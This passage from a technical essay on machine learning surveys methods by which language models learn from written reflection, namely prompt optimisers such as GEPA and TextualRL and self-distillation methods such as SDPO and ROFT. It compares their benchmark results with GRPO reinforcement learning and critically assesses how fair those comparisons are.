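where $C_t$ is the context, $\tau_t$ the record of the attempt and $r_t$ its result. The function $g$ is the reflection and $f$ is the edit. They compare $g$ to the gradient in ordinary training and $f$ to the change in the weights, but they don't claim that the two are mathematically alike. A diagnosis can be vague, contradictory or simply wrong in ways that a gradient can't be. On the other hand, $g$ can pick out a single step of the attempt, while a basic policy gradient update multiplies every token by the same number. In Stuhlmüller's example of the failed product launch, $g$ is the reasoning by which he ruled out a confusing design.

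### From self-criticism to playbooks

In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent criticises its own attempt in words and keeps the criticism in its context for later attempts. ProTeGi (2023) uses criticism drawn from a batch of failures to edit a prompt that serves many tasks. TextGrad (2024) passes criticism back through systems that call a language model several times. Agentic Context Engineering (2026) replaces the single block of instructions with a structured playbook, so an update can change a few entries without altering the others.

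According to Vassilyev and colleagues, early prompt optimisation was mostly a search for wording that would draw out what a model already knew, because models followed instructions poorly. Current models can carry out a written strategy, so a lesson can contain something the model didn't already know.

Vassilyev and colleagues argue that familiar problems of machine learning also arise when the lessons are text. If the reflecting model rewrites the playbook after one odd failure, the instructions swing back and forth. A fix for a new case can also overwrite a strategy that used to work. Borrowing remedies from ordinary training, they reflect on tasks in batches, make several attempts at each, return to tasks the agent failed earlier, and keep a record of past edits. They tested these remedies on tasks that involved using apps, researching on the web and judging answers. Measures that improved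 the diagnosis of failures helped most consistently, but the best combination varied with the task.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The most direct comparison with RL comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves systems that contain one or more prompts. A question-answering system, for instance, might have one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. GEPA starts from a pool that contains only the original system, and scores it on a set of validation tasks. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

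1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of the parent's prompts to change, taking each in turn.
3. Run the parent on three training tasks, and keep the full record of each attempt, its score and any feedback in words.
4. Give all this to the reflecting model, which writes a new version of the prompt.
5. Run the changed system on the same three tasks. If its average score is no better, discard it.
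6. If it is better, score the new system on every validation task and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the system with the best average validation score. In step 4, the reflecting model is instructed to write down any strategy that would work more widely and niche facts about the task, since the agent may not have access to those facts later.

Three tasks are a weak test. If a rewrite makes no difference and the system solves half its tasks, the second run will beat the first 34% of the time by luck. Testing on the small batch throws out bad rewrites with little compute, but the final choice has to be based on the full validation set.

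The choice of parent in step 1 is where the "Pareto" in the name comes in. Always picking the system with the best average tends to get stuck, because the search keeps trying to improve one strategy that has nothing left to give. GEPA keeps every system that has the top score on at least one validation task, unless another system does at least as well on every task and better on some. Suppose the pool contains three systems with these results:

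| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GEPA drops B because A matches or beats it on every task. It keeps C, which has the worst average, because only C can do Task 4. GEPA then picks a parent at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads, so it picks A 75% of the time and C 25%. Later rewrites can therefore still use whatever lets C do Task 4.

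This rule accounts for much of GEPA's success. In tests on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points. Always choosing the best system as the parent, with the same reflection step, improved it by 6.1 points. A version of GEPA also merges two systems by taking some prompts from each. Merging slightly improved results with GPT-4.1 Mini but worsened them with Qwen3 8B.

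A prompt from HotpotQA, a search task whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, shows what the lessons look like. The system searches once with the original question, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second query. The starting prompt for that second query was one line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final version for GPT-4.1 Mini fills most of a page. It includes an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the question's subjects, with instructions to use the second to look for a connected subject that is still missing and to avoid "merely paraphrasing the original question". If the first search found the population of a small civil parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

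GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 69%, though the prompt containing this lesson was only one of those GEPA could change. GRPO would have needed many repetitions to produce the same pattern. A person can also read the lesson and delete it, though how much that helps an overseer is a separate question.

### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA and GRPO on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. In HoVer, the system must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether the system follows exact constraints, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the system must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details. The other two new tasks are sets of mathematics problems.

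| Task | Original prompt | GRPO (24,000 rollouts) | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

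GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, and GRPO gained 3.7. Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. On the other four tasks, the methods differ by less than a point on average. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, but only by nine answers out of 150 (30 problems with five attempts at each).

The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

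The main problem with the comparison is that the two methods received different information. On the search tasks, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found, which are part of the answer key, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's lead was largest on these tasks, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of better feedback. PUPA is a fairer case because the feedback there was little more than the two numbers that make up the score. GEPA still led by five points on it.

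Agrawal and colleagues could reply that this difference is the point of GEPA. When code fails to compile, the compiler prints an error message, but ordinary RL discards it and uses only a reward of 0. This is a good argument for using the message. To show that reflection with fixed weights is the best way to use it, they would also need to compare GEPA with methods that use such feedback to change the weights.

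GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage because the main runs trained rank-16 adapters instead of the whole model, but this probably matters less. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters could match full training in RL, and Agrawal and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. Their GRPO runs may also have been weak, which would be a more serious problem. They tried several settings by hand, but 24,000 rollouts improved HotpotQA by only one point. Each training step used 48 rollouts, compared with 768 in Khatri and colleagues' standard batch.

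The rollout counts, by contrast, understate GEPA's efficiency. Most of its rollouts went to validation, which helps to choose between prompts but gives the reflecting model no feedback to learn from. GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results, and on one task it matched GRPO's best validation score after six. GRPO's count of 24,000 excludes its validation runs, which took place every 20 steps and would add another 7,500 rollouts on a task with 300 validation examples.

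Reflection also used little extra computation. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA called the reflecting model between 17 and 90 times per task, or once for every 20 to 211 rollouts.

The laboratory that runs a hundred experiments a week would need more than four and a half years for GRPO's 24,000 attempts. It would need between four and sixteen months for GEPA's, mostly for validation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest smaller validation sets as future work, which slow tasks would need.

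GEPA can also improve a model whose weights only its developer can change, and prompts developed for one model can help another. Prompts written by and for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

An early experiment suggests that a prompt can supply knowledge a model lacks. GPT-4o wrote small programs for a new type of AMD processor and was scored on how fully each program used the chip. With up to ten revisions per program, it averaged 4%. Looking up passages in the technical manuals raised the average to 16%. A single prompt from GEPA raised it to 27% without lookups at the time of use, though the feedback GEPA used to write the prompt could include manual pages relevant to an error. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the prompt on the same tasks they scored it on, so the result is weak evidence of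 how well the prompt would work for new programs.

### When finding the mistake saves attempts

GEPA needed few attempts to learn by reflection. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) explains mathematically why this can happen in a simpler case, in which a model tries the same problem repeatedly and keeps its failed attempts in context.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each step the model picks at random between a right and a wrong option. An independent attempt has about a one in a million chance of success, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Now suppose that after every failure the model finds the first wrong step and never takes it again. Each failure eliminates one of the 20 possible first mistakes, so the model must succeed by its 21st attempt. Finding the first mistake rules out every solution that repeats it, which is about half a million solutions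 if the mistake is in the first step.

A model that can find only late mistakes gains almost nothing from reflection. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection finds errors in the first half of a solution only after exhausting those in the second half, the chance of a correct first step does not change for about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, where $n$ is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is about a thousand attempts.

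Real reflection is less reliable, so their main result allows for errors. Each time the model marks a step as wrong, the odds of taking it again fall by a factor of $e^{\eta}$. For long problems, if the model doesn't have to see a mistake many times before it can recognise it, the number of attempts grows roughly as

$$\frac{nW}{p_r\,\eta}\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $W$ is the number of options at each step, $p_r$ is the chance that reflection finds the first mistake, and $\gamma$ is the model's smallest chance of continuing correctly at any point on a correct path. The length $n$ multiplies the total, whereas in independent sampling it is an exponent. Because of the logarithm, even a quite unlikely step doesn't add many attempts. But $\gamma$ can't be zero, so reflection, like RL, can't help if the model would never take a necessary step.

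Some errors in reflection do more harm than others. If the model sometimes flags a correct step as wrong, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to how often this happens. If it finds mistakes late, the number grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Praise is riskier than criticism because encouraging a wrong step always lowers the chance of success, and it is hard to know that a step is right before solving the problem.

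The evidence from real models is mixed. When Wolf and colleagues planted one error in simple arithmetic and algebra, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model quite often identified the exact step. On AIME problems, they estimated a small R1-distilled model's chance of success before and after each self-correction. Most corrections changed little, some made success less likely, and a few helped a lot. Models also returned to approaches they had already rejected, which caused many of the failures. The theory assumes they won't do this.

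The theory may explain GEPA's large gains on the search tasks, although it covers repeated attempts at one problem and GEPA applies lessons from one problem to others. Feedback that lists the missing documents at each stage shows where the search first went wrong, so the reflecting model doesn't have to infer it.

### What the reflecting model should read

If diagnosis is what makes the method work, a reflecting model should do better when it sees informative examples. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, tested this with a search inspired by GEPA. They used Qwen3.5-9B both to do the tasks and to write the reflections. In each of 20 rounds, the model answered 20 training questions and wrote five new prompts, each based on a different set of three answers. Zhou and Cheng compared nine strategies on five datasets. Six of them, with accuracy averaged over all five datasets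 and on two that gave very different results, are:

| What the reflecting model read | Average | LiveBench-Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, no reflection | 45.9 | 34.0 | 65.3 |
| Failures only | 53.9 | 67.7 | 62.2 |
| A balance of failures and successes | 53.4 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| No examples in every other round | 51.1 | 46.6 | 62.7 |
| No examples, but a test of each new prompt | 50.4 | 46.3 | 63.3 |
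| A random sample of answers | 49.6 | 47.3 | 64.9 |
| No examples and no such test | 47.3 | 40.8 | 61.8 |

Reading failed attempts worked best on average, mostly because it nearly doubled the score on LiveBench-Math. This fits Wolf and colleagues' view that ruling out mistakes is safer than reinforcing apparent successes.

In the fifth row, the model wrote new prompts without seeing any attempts, and a test on three examples determined which ones were kept. This did slightly better than reading a random sample of answers. With LiveBench-Math excluded, it also beat reading failures, by 51.4% to 50.4%. Part of what looks like learning from experience may therefore come from the model making good guesses and the test selecting the best ones. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, so differences of a few points could be luck.

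On GPQA, all eight strategies that changed the prompt raised the score on the examples used to choose it but lowered the test score, though some only slightly. On IFBench, the nine strategies gained 10.7 points on the examples used for selection and 2.9 on the test. When a search tries many prompts and keeps the highest scorer, it favours those that happen to suit the examples.

On HotpotQA, six of the nine prompt searches found nothing better than the starting prompt, although GEPA had gained 20 points there. This isn't a failed replication, because the setups differed. GEPA's system wrote its own search queries, which gave the reflecting model something to fix, while Zhou and Cheng's model had to answer from three paragraphs chosen in advance.

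### Comparing several attempts at the same task

It is often hard to tell from one attempt why it succeeded or failed. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) borrows GRPO's solution of comparing several attempts at the same task, and makes four with the same context. If some succeed and others fail, a reflecting model looks for the earliest point at which they diverge and proposes at most one rule. If all four fail, GRPO would have nothing to learn from. TextualRL instead groups several such tasks and looks for a shared cause, but it can only guess at a fix because it has no successful attempt to compare with.

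TextualRL then checks each proposed rule against evidence from the other tasks. In one example, a rule requires the agent to give only the answer, but another attempt succeeded with the answer in the required field and an explanation outside it. The reflecting model narrows the rule to allow this. The system applies at most four edits at a time and keeps them only if the agent's score on validation tasks goes up.

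Huai and colleagues tested this on question answering, spreadsheets, office documents, document images, mathematics and simulated household tasks. GPT-5.5's average rose from 58.8% to 83.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 55.6% to 71.0%. Part of GPT-5.5's gain came from having any instructions at all, since guidance written by people raised its average to 73.7%, but the same kind of guidance added only half a point for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.5 wrote the reflections for both models. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its own, it reached 69.7%.

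The same study includes an outside test of GEPA. Across five models and six benchmarks, GEPA beat the unassisted model in 26 of 30 cases, matched it in one and fell below it in three. This supports the claim that GEPA improves a fixed model, and it comes from researchers with a rival method to promote. It does not test whether GEPA beats GRPO, because Huai and colleagues did not train any weights.

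### Limits of lessons stored as text

When a policy gradient update gives credit to the wrong step, it usually changes the weights only slightly, and later rollouts can cancel the error. A wrong sentence in the instructions can affect every later task at once. In Huai and colleagues' tests, the model did worse with TextGrad's instructions than with no added instructions in 14 of 30 cases. On the mathematics benchmark, one Qwen model's score fell from 31.2% to 7.2%. GEPA and TextualRL reduce this risk by testing each change before adopting it. Stuhlmüller can't test the lesson he drew from his product's failure in the same way, because he can't relaunch the product on 300 validation tasks.

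The context window also limits how many lessons an agent can use at once. A thousand lessons of 50 tokens each would take up 50,000 tokens, three times the space that Agrawal and colleagues allowed. Newer models can take in more, but they have to process the lessons again for every task, whereas a change to the weights adds no text to process. An agent can keep its lessons in a separate memory and look up a few at a time, but then it has to recognise which ones apply. It can also shorten them, but this may delete the exception that made a rule correct.

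Lessons seem to transfer between models more easily than between tasks. Instructions that TextualRL developed for Qwen3.8-27B worked about as well on two other Qwen models as instructions developed for those models. But TextualRL and GEPA both developed separate instructions for each benchmark. IFBench is a harder test of transfer because its test questions use constraints absent from training. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score there by only 1.7 points, and the version of GEPA with merging lowered the model's score by 8.7.

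The improvement may also stop early. With TextualRL, Qwen3.8-27B made most of its gains in the first two of four passes through the training tasks, and going from four attempts per task to eight added 0.1 points. RL runs level off too, but often only after thousands of steps. Stuhlmüller wanted a replacement for RL that keeps improving with more computation, and these methods do not yet do that.

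Learning by written reflection still usually involves RL, because the models that write the reflections have usually been trained with it. Wolf and colleagues found that, in a simplified model of this training, a language model makes the best use of noisy reflections by avoiding a step more strongly each time it marks that step as wrong. The same rule makes their search efficient. Reflection with fixed weights may therefore work as well as it does because RL has already taught the model to reflect.

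Some skills may be impossible to describe well enough for a model to follow. People can't learn to ride a bicycle from a list of instructions, and some habits of reasoning may be similar. In one small example, Zhang and colleagues' base model got worse when they inserted the word "Wait" by a fixed rule. The RL-trained model, by contrast, had learned when to stop and check, and that knowledge was in its weights.

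## Turning reflection into changes in the weights

A system can train a skill into its weights even if nobody can write that skill down as usable instructions. It first works out a better answer slowly, then trains itself to produce that answer quickly. Game-playing programs did this years before language models could write reflections.

### Search first, then imitate

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named the idea expert iteration in 2017. The title of their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, alludes to Kahneman. A fast network suggests moves. A slow tree search, called the expert, uses the network to explore what would follow from each move, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. The network then trains to imitate the expert. The next search starts from a better network, so the expert improves too.

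AlphaZero trains its network to match the results of its own search. Suppose that in some position the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The program then explores hundreds of continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. If it finds a strong reply to A, it shifts towards B, and may end up trying B 70% of the time and A 20%. Those shares become the training target. The program adjusts the weights so that the network, given the same position, would give B about 70% before any search. The network also learns to predict who will win, and the search uses this prediction to judge positions without playing them out.

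AlphaZero's training is RL, because the result of each game is a reward and the search evaluates moves based on those results. It is also more deliberate than a policy gradient update such as GRPO's, which would make every move of a lost game less likely if other games in the group had been won. AlphaZero's target for each move comes from comparing the alternatives at that point, so a good move in a lost game can still become more likely. But this deliberation is only about which move to play, and doesn't extend to what a defeat shows about AlphaZero's play in general.

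The method depends on a model that can reliably evaluate unfinished positions. DeepSeek could not train one when it tried tree search for R1, so a language model needs another source of better answers.

### A teacher that marks every token

One source of training signal is a stronger model. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. It can then fail as Stephane Ross's imitation driver did, because it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines Lab promoted in 2025, resembles Ross's fix for his driver in that the student trains on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as likelier than the student did, and lowers the others.

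The student therefore learns from its own attempts, as in RL, and gets a signal on every token, as in imitation. The drawback is that this requires an existing better model, which a laboratory training the best model in the world doesn't have.

### Rereading an attempt with the error message in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model as both student and teacher. The teacher's only advantage is that it has more information. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), repeats these steps:

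1. The model makes several attempts at a problem.
2. The environment returns feedback on each one. For a program, this might be a message that line 73 divided by zero, with the input that caused it.
3. The training program builds a second prompt from the question, a successful attempt from the same group if there is one, and the error message if the attempt failed.
4. It places the original attempt after this prompt and computes how likely the model now finds each token. The model writes nothing new.
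5. It changes the weights so that the model, without the feedback, moves towards the probabilities it gave with the feedback.

The last step is a policy gradient update with a different advantage. GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, uses

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_{i,t} = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

and SDPO uses

$$A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

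Here $x$ is the question, $f_i$ the feedback on attempt $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ the attempt before token $t$, and $v$ any token that could come next. The GRPO advantage doesn't depend on $t$. In SDPO, a token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes that token more likely and negative if less likely.

In one example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n," without a corrected program. With the feedback in view, most tokens were about as likely as before, but the part that adds 1 became much less likely. To illustrate with invented figures, if the plus sign's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, its advantage is log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9. If the probability of a closing bracket in the same position rises from 0.04 to 0.93, its advantage is about +3.1, even though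 the model never wrote a bracket there.

SDPO computes an advantage for each of the 100 most likely tokens at every position, plus one for all the rest, so a 500-token program gets 50,500 advantages where GRPO gives it one. All the new information in them comes from the feedback, which may be one line long. The model uses its existing knowledge of Python to turn that line into a judgement on each token, so the judgements will be poor if the model knows little Python.

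Updating the teacher too quickly can also destabilize training. When the researchers used the latest version of the model as the teacher, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% when they froze the teacher at its starting weights, and 49.3% when they updated its weights slowly toward the student's.

### What SDPO gained

The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, which Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the time before this training. SDPO raised this to 48.8% and GRPO to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generations. The researchers trained and scored both methods on the same problems, with a random half of the tests available during training. The comparison is therefore fair, but the scores don't show how well either model would do on new problems.

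SDPO had feedback that GRPO lacked, as GEPA did in its comparison with GRPO. To test how much of the gain came from this feedback, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages within each attempt, so that every token got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still clearly beat GRPO, and the full version did better still, so both the extra information and the finer credit assignment helped. In a separate test, students reached 39.9% when the teacher had only error messages, 42.6% when it had only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it had both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat that attempt.

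SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. It was small for Qwen3-0.6B, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from an older model family. Mixing the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-weight one. This is what one would expect if SDPO depends on a model's ability to recognise its own mistakes. But eight billion weights is still small, and the trend may not continue to the largest models.

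Hübotter and colleagues also tried tasks where the environment returns only a score. There, the teacher's extra information is a successful attempt at the same question, so SDPO has nothing to work with if every attempt fails. These are the best accuracies that each method reached within five hours of training:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
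| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO led by about three points on average, but nine tenths of that lead came from chemistry. On the other four tasks, its average lead was only 0.4 points. GRPO scored higher on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo. In biology, SDPO was well ahead of this version of GRPO after one hour but behind it after five. Khatri and colleagues' scaling curves also showed that a method that improves faster early in a run can level off at a lower score.

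SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and a remark that it was going in circles, and got the answer wrong. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Ord attributed part of RL's shallow scaling slope to attempts growing longer during training, so a method that keeps them short might scale better, but five-hour runs are too short to test this.

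### Feedback in the context or in the weights

The GEPA experiments left open whether feedback does more good in a prompt or in the weights. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two directly on nine very hard programming problems. On each of them, the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. They gave three methods up to 2,750 attempts per problem and repeated each run five times:

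| What happens to the feedback | Chance of finding a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every attempt is independent | 41.5% |
| It stays in the context for later attempts | 35.6% |
| SDPO trains it into the weights after every 16 attempts | 53.2% |

One problem gave way only to SDPO, on attempt 321. GRPO could not have started learning until the first success.

Keeping the feedback in the context did worse than ignoring it. The context filled up after about 1,000 attempts on average, and the program then dropped the oldest feedback. This is cruder than using GEPA's condensed instructions, so the result is stronger evidence against accumulating raw feedback than against written lessons. The sample is also tiny, and the researchers kept only problems that at least one method had solved.

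### Training on the explanation alone

SDPO changes the probabilities of the tokens in an attempt. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, don't train on the attempt at all. In Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), an agent tries to fix a fault in a piece of software, then gets a shortened record of what it did, usually with the test results, and writes four short explanations. The training program makes those explanations more likely, token by token, by minimising

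$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{(h,\,y)} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h,\, y_{<j})$$

where $h$ is the record of an attempt, $y$ an explanation of it, and $T$ the total number of tokens in the explanations. This is the same rule as in pretraining. The agent doesn't have the explanations in its context on later tasks, so any benefit has to come through the weights.

Under the instructions, each explanation should cover one decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if it was wrong, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. The instructions also include a warning that an attempt can pass despite bad decisions or fail despite good ones. In one failed attempt, the agent renamed a parameter in a database library because it clashed with a name that users might choose, but missed the same clash in a second function. The explanation covered this omission and included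 the lesson that related functions should be checked whenever an internal name can collide with a user's. Stuhlmüller reasoned similarly about his failed product launch.

Training on explanations can change actions because the same weights produce both. After a single update, the model's predictions shifted 3.45 times as much in its reasoning as in its tool calls.

Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 software tasks and tested it on others:

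| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO after 40 updates | ROFT after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 44.2% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) | 23.9% | 25.3% | 29.0% |

The paper's abstract gives ROFT's score on SWE-bench Pro as 26.8%, but the main text and appendix give 29.0%. The appendix also gives a count of 212 tasks solved, which makes 29.0% the more likely figure. On SWE-bench Verified, ROFT led by six tasks out of 500, or 1.2 points, and chance alone can easily move a score by two points in a test of that size. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT led 58.8% to 55.8% after 20 updates of each method.

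The evidence that ROFT trains faster is stronger. ROFT reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after ten updates and 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%. Over 40 updates, ROFT used 6,035 attempts and GRPO used 11,576.

ROFT's average training reward peaked at 0.563 near update 18 and had fallen to 0.483 by update 40, so the table shows ROFT close to its best. Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations became repetitive as the same tasks were repeated, and they found that the explanations did become less varied. Karpathy had warned of this kind of repetition. GRPO's training reward kept rising for longer, although its SWE-bench Verified score had fallen to 46.0% by update 90.

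### How much the explanations contribute

It is unclear how much of ROFT's gain over the untrained model comes from reflection, because a simpler method achieved more than half of it. Light and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate its own earlier attempts, good and bad, without explanations. This copy scored 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified. ROFT scored 2.2 points higher, which could be chance. Training on explanations that the untrained model wrote once, about a fixed set of its attempts, was enough to reach 48.0%.

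The individual steps give better evidence that explanations assign credit. GPT-6 Astra labelled 14,200 steps from the untrained model's attempts as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. After ten updates, ROFT had made 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones more likely, compared with 44% and 45% for GRPO. GRPO had therefore hardly begun to separate correct steps from incorrect ones, which was Karpathy's complaint about RL, while training on explanations had separated them somewhat without a reward on any step. Nobody independently audited the labels, but errors in them would not obviously favour ROFT.

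The model solved 246 of the 500 tasks whether or not its explanations were written with the final test result. Without that result, it could still use the results of tests it had run itself. Preparing for training still required the final tests, because people had run them to choose the 767 training tasks, keeping those that the untrained model solved only some of the time.

Light and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model, each on a single task that the untrained model had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on a task from the mathematics library SymPy, 3.29% on one from the chip-design toolset SymbiFlow, and 0.73% on a third. The untrained model may still have had some chance of solving these tasks, since a model with a 1.75% success rate fails 64 times in a row about a third of the time. Showing that training made the difference would require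 giving the untrained model the same number of attempts, 2,560. The evidence is stronger for a fourth task, which the model solved twice in the first 64 attempts (3%) and 12% of the time by update 40.

### Criticism from another model

A model can also learn from outside criticism. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had Qwen3-235B criticise the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which then tried again. Ordinary RL over both attempts mostly taught the smaller model to use criticism. On a logic puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, its unaided first attempts were right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than after RL without criticism.

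Song and colleagues' first remedy trains the model to produce its improved second answer on the first attempt. They weight each second answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose a quarter of first answers succeed and, after criticism, every second answer does. Each second answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If they subtracted the average reward of the second answers instead, the advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

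Their second remedy adds the task of predicting the critic's comments to ordinary RL. This resembles ROFT, except that the comments come from another model and training still uses the reward.

| Test, first attempt only | Untrained | GRPO | Imitating second answers | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
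| Story writing (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are very large on the puzzle and modest in mathematics. The first remedy worked much less well when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was right, so the content of the criticism mattered. But the critic has almost thirty times as many weights as the learner, so some of the gain is probably knowledge passed down from a stronger model, and the experiment can't show how much.

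Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, which revises text without changing the weights. It scored 8.25 on story writing, better than GRPO, but 5.5% on the puzzle, no better than the untrained model. Written feedback may be enough to convey what makes a good story, but this kind of puzzle seems to need training that changes the weights.

### Changing the prompt and the weights together

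Evolutionary System Prompt Learning (E-SPL) uses reinforcement learning to change a model's weights and reflection to edit its system prompts. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, keep a pool of prompts, each containing a list of strategies. In every round, the model attempts the same problems with several of these prompts. A policy gradient update then changes the weights based on comparisons between attempts made with the same prompt. The method also uses these attempts to compare the prompts and select a winner. A frozen copy of the model writes down lessons from the winning prompt's attempts and uses them to edit the prompt, and the new version joins the pool. Some rounds also combine parts of several prompts.

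The weights keep changing, so a prompt that scored 60% last week may not be better than one that scores 55% today. Ranking the prompts within each round makes the comparison fair, because every prompt is tested on the same problems with the same weights. TrueSkill, a rating system developed for matching players in games, then combines the results across rounds.

The mathematics tests used DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, far more than the models in the SDPO and ROFT experiments. After training on past AIME problems, the model scored 38.8% with RL alone and 45.1% with E-SPL on a harder set called BeyondAIME. Extra computation explains little of this, since E-SPL still scored 15% higher, in relative terms, than a GRPO run with the same compute. The gains on two other mathematics competitions were 4.3 and 2.7 points.

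Changing only the prompts beat RL on two of the three mathematics tests. On questions that required repeated searches, changing only the prompts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 34.0%, compared with 44.2% for RL and 48.6% for E-SPL. E-SPL's lead over RL was about three of the 64 test questions. GEPA had beaten GRPO most clearly on search tasks, so neither study supports a rule about which kind of task suits prompt changes.

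Zhang and colleagues suggest that facts and strategies end up in the prompt and practised skill in the weights. The prompts do contain strategies, such as testing small cases first, but the idea that the weights hold a complementary kind of knowledge remains a hypothesis. Some of the written lessons are wrong. One gives a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product, but for four consecutive whole numbers it gives 12 instead of 24. The model evidently did well enough with the flawed rule for it to be kept.

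### Whether this is deliberate learning

Hübotter and colleagues argue that RL itself is sound and that the main problem is reducing an outcome to one number. Their results support this, since the model still learned by trial and error and learned faster when the result included an explanation. Song and colleagues' experiment with verdicts that lacked explanations also supports it. The objection that models learn too little from each attempt under RL therefore applies mostly to the single-number reward.

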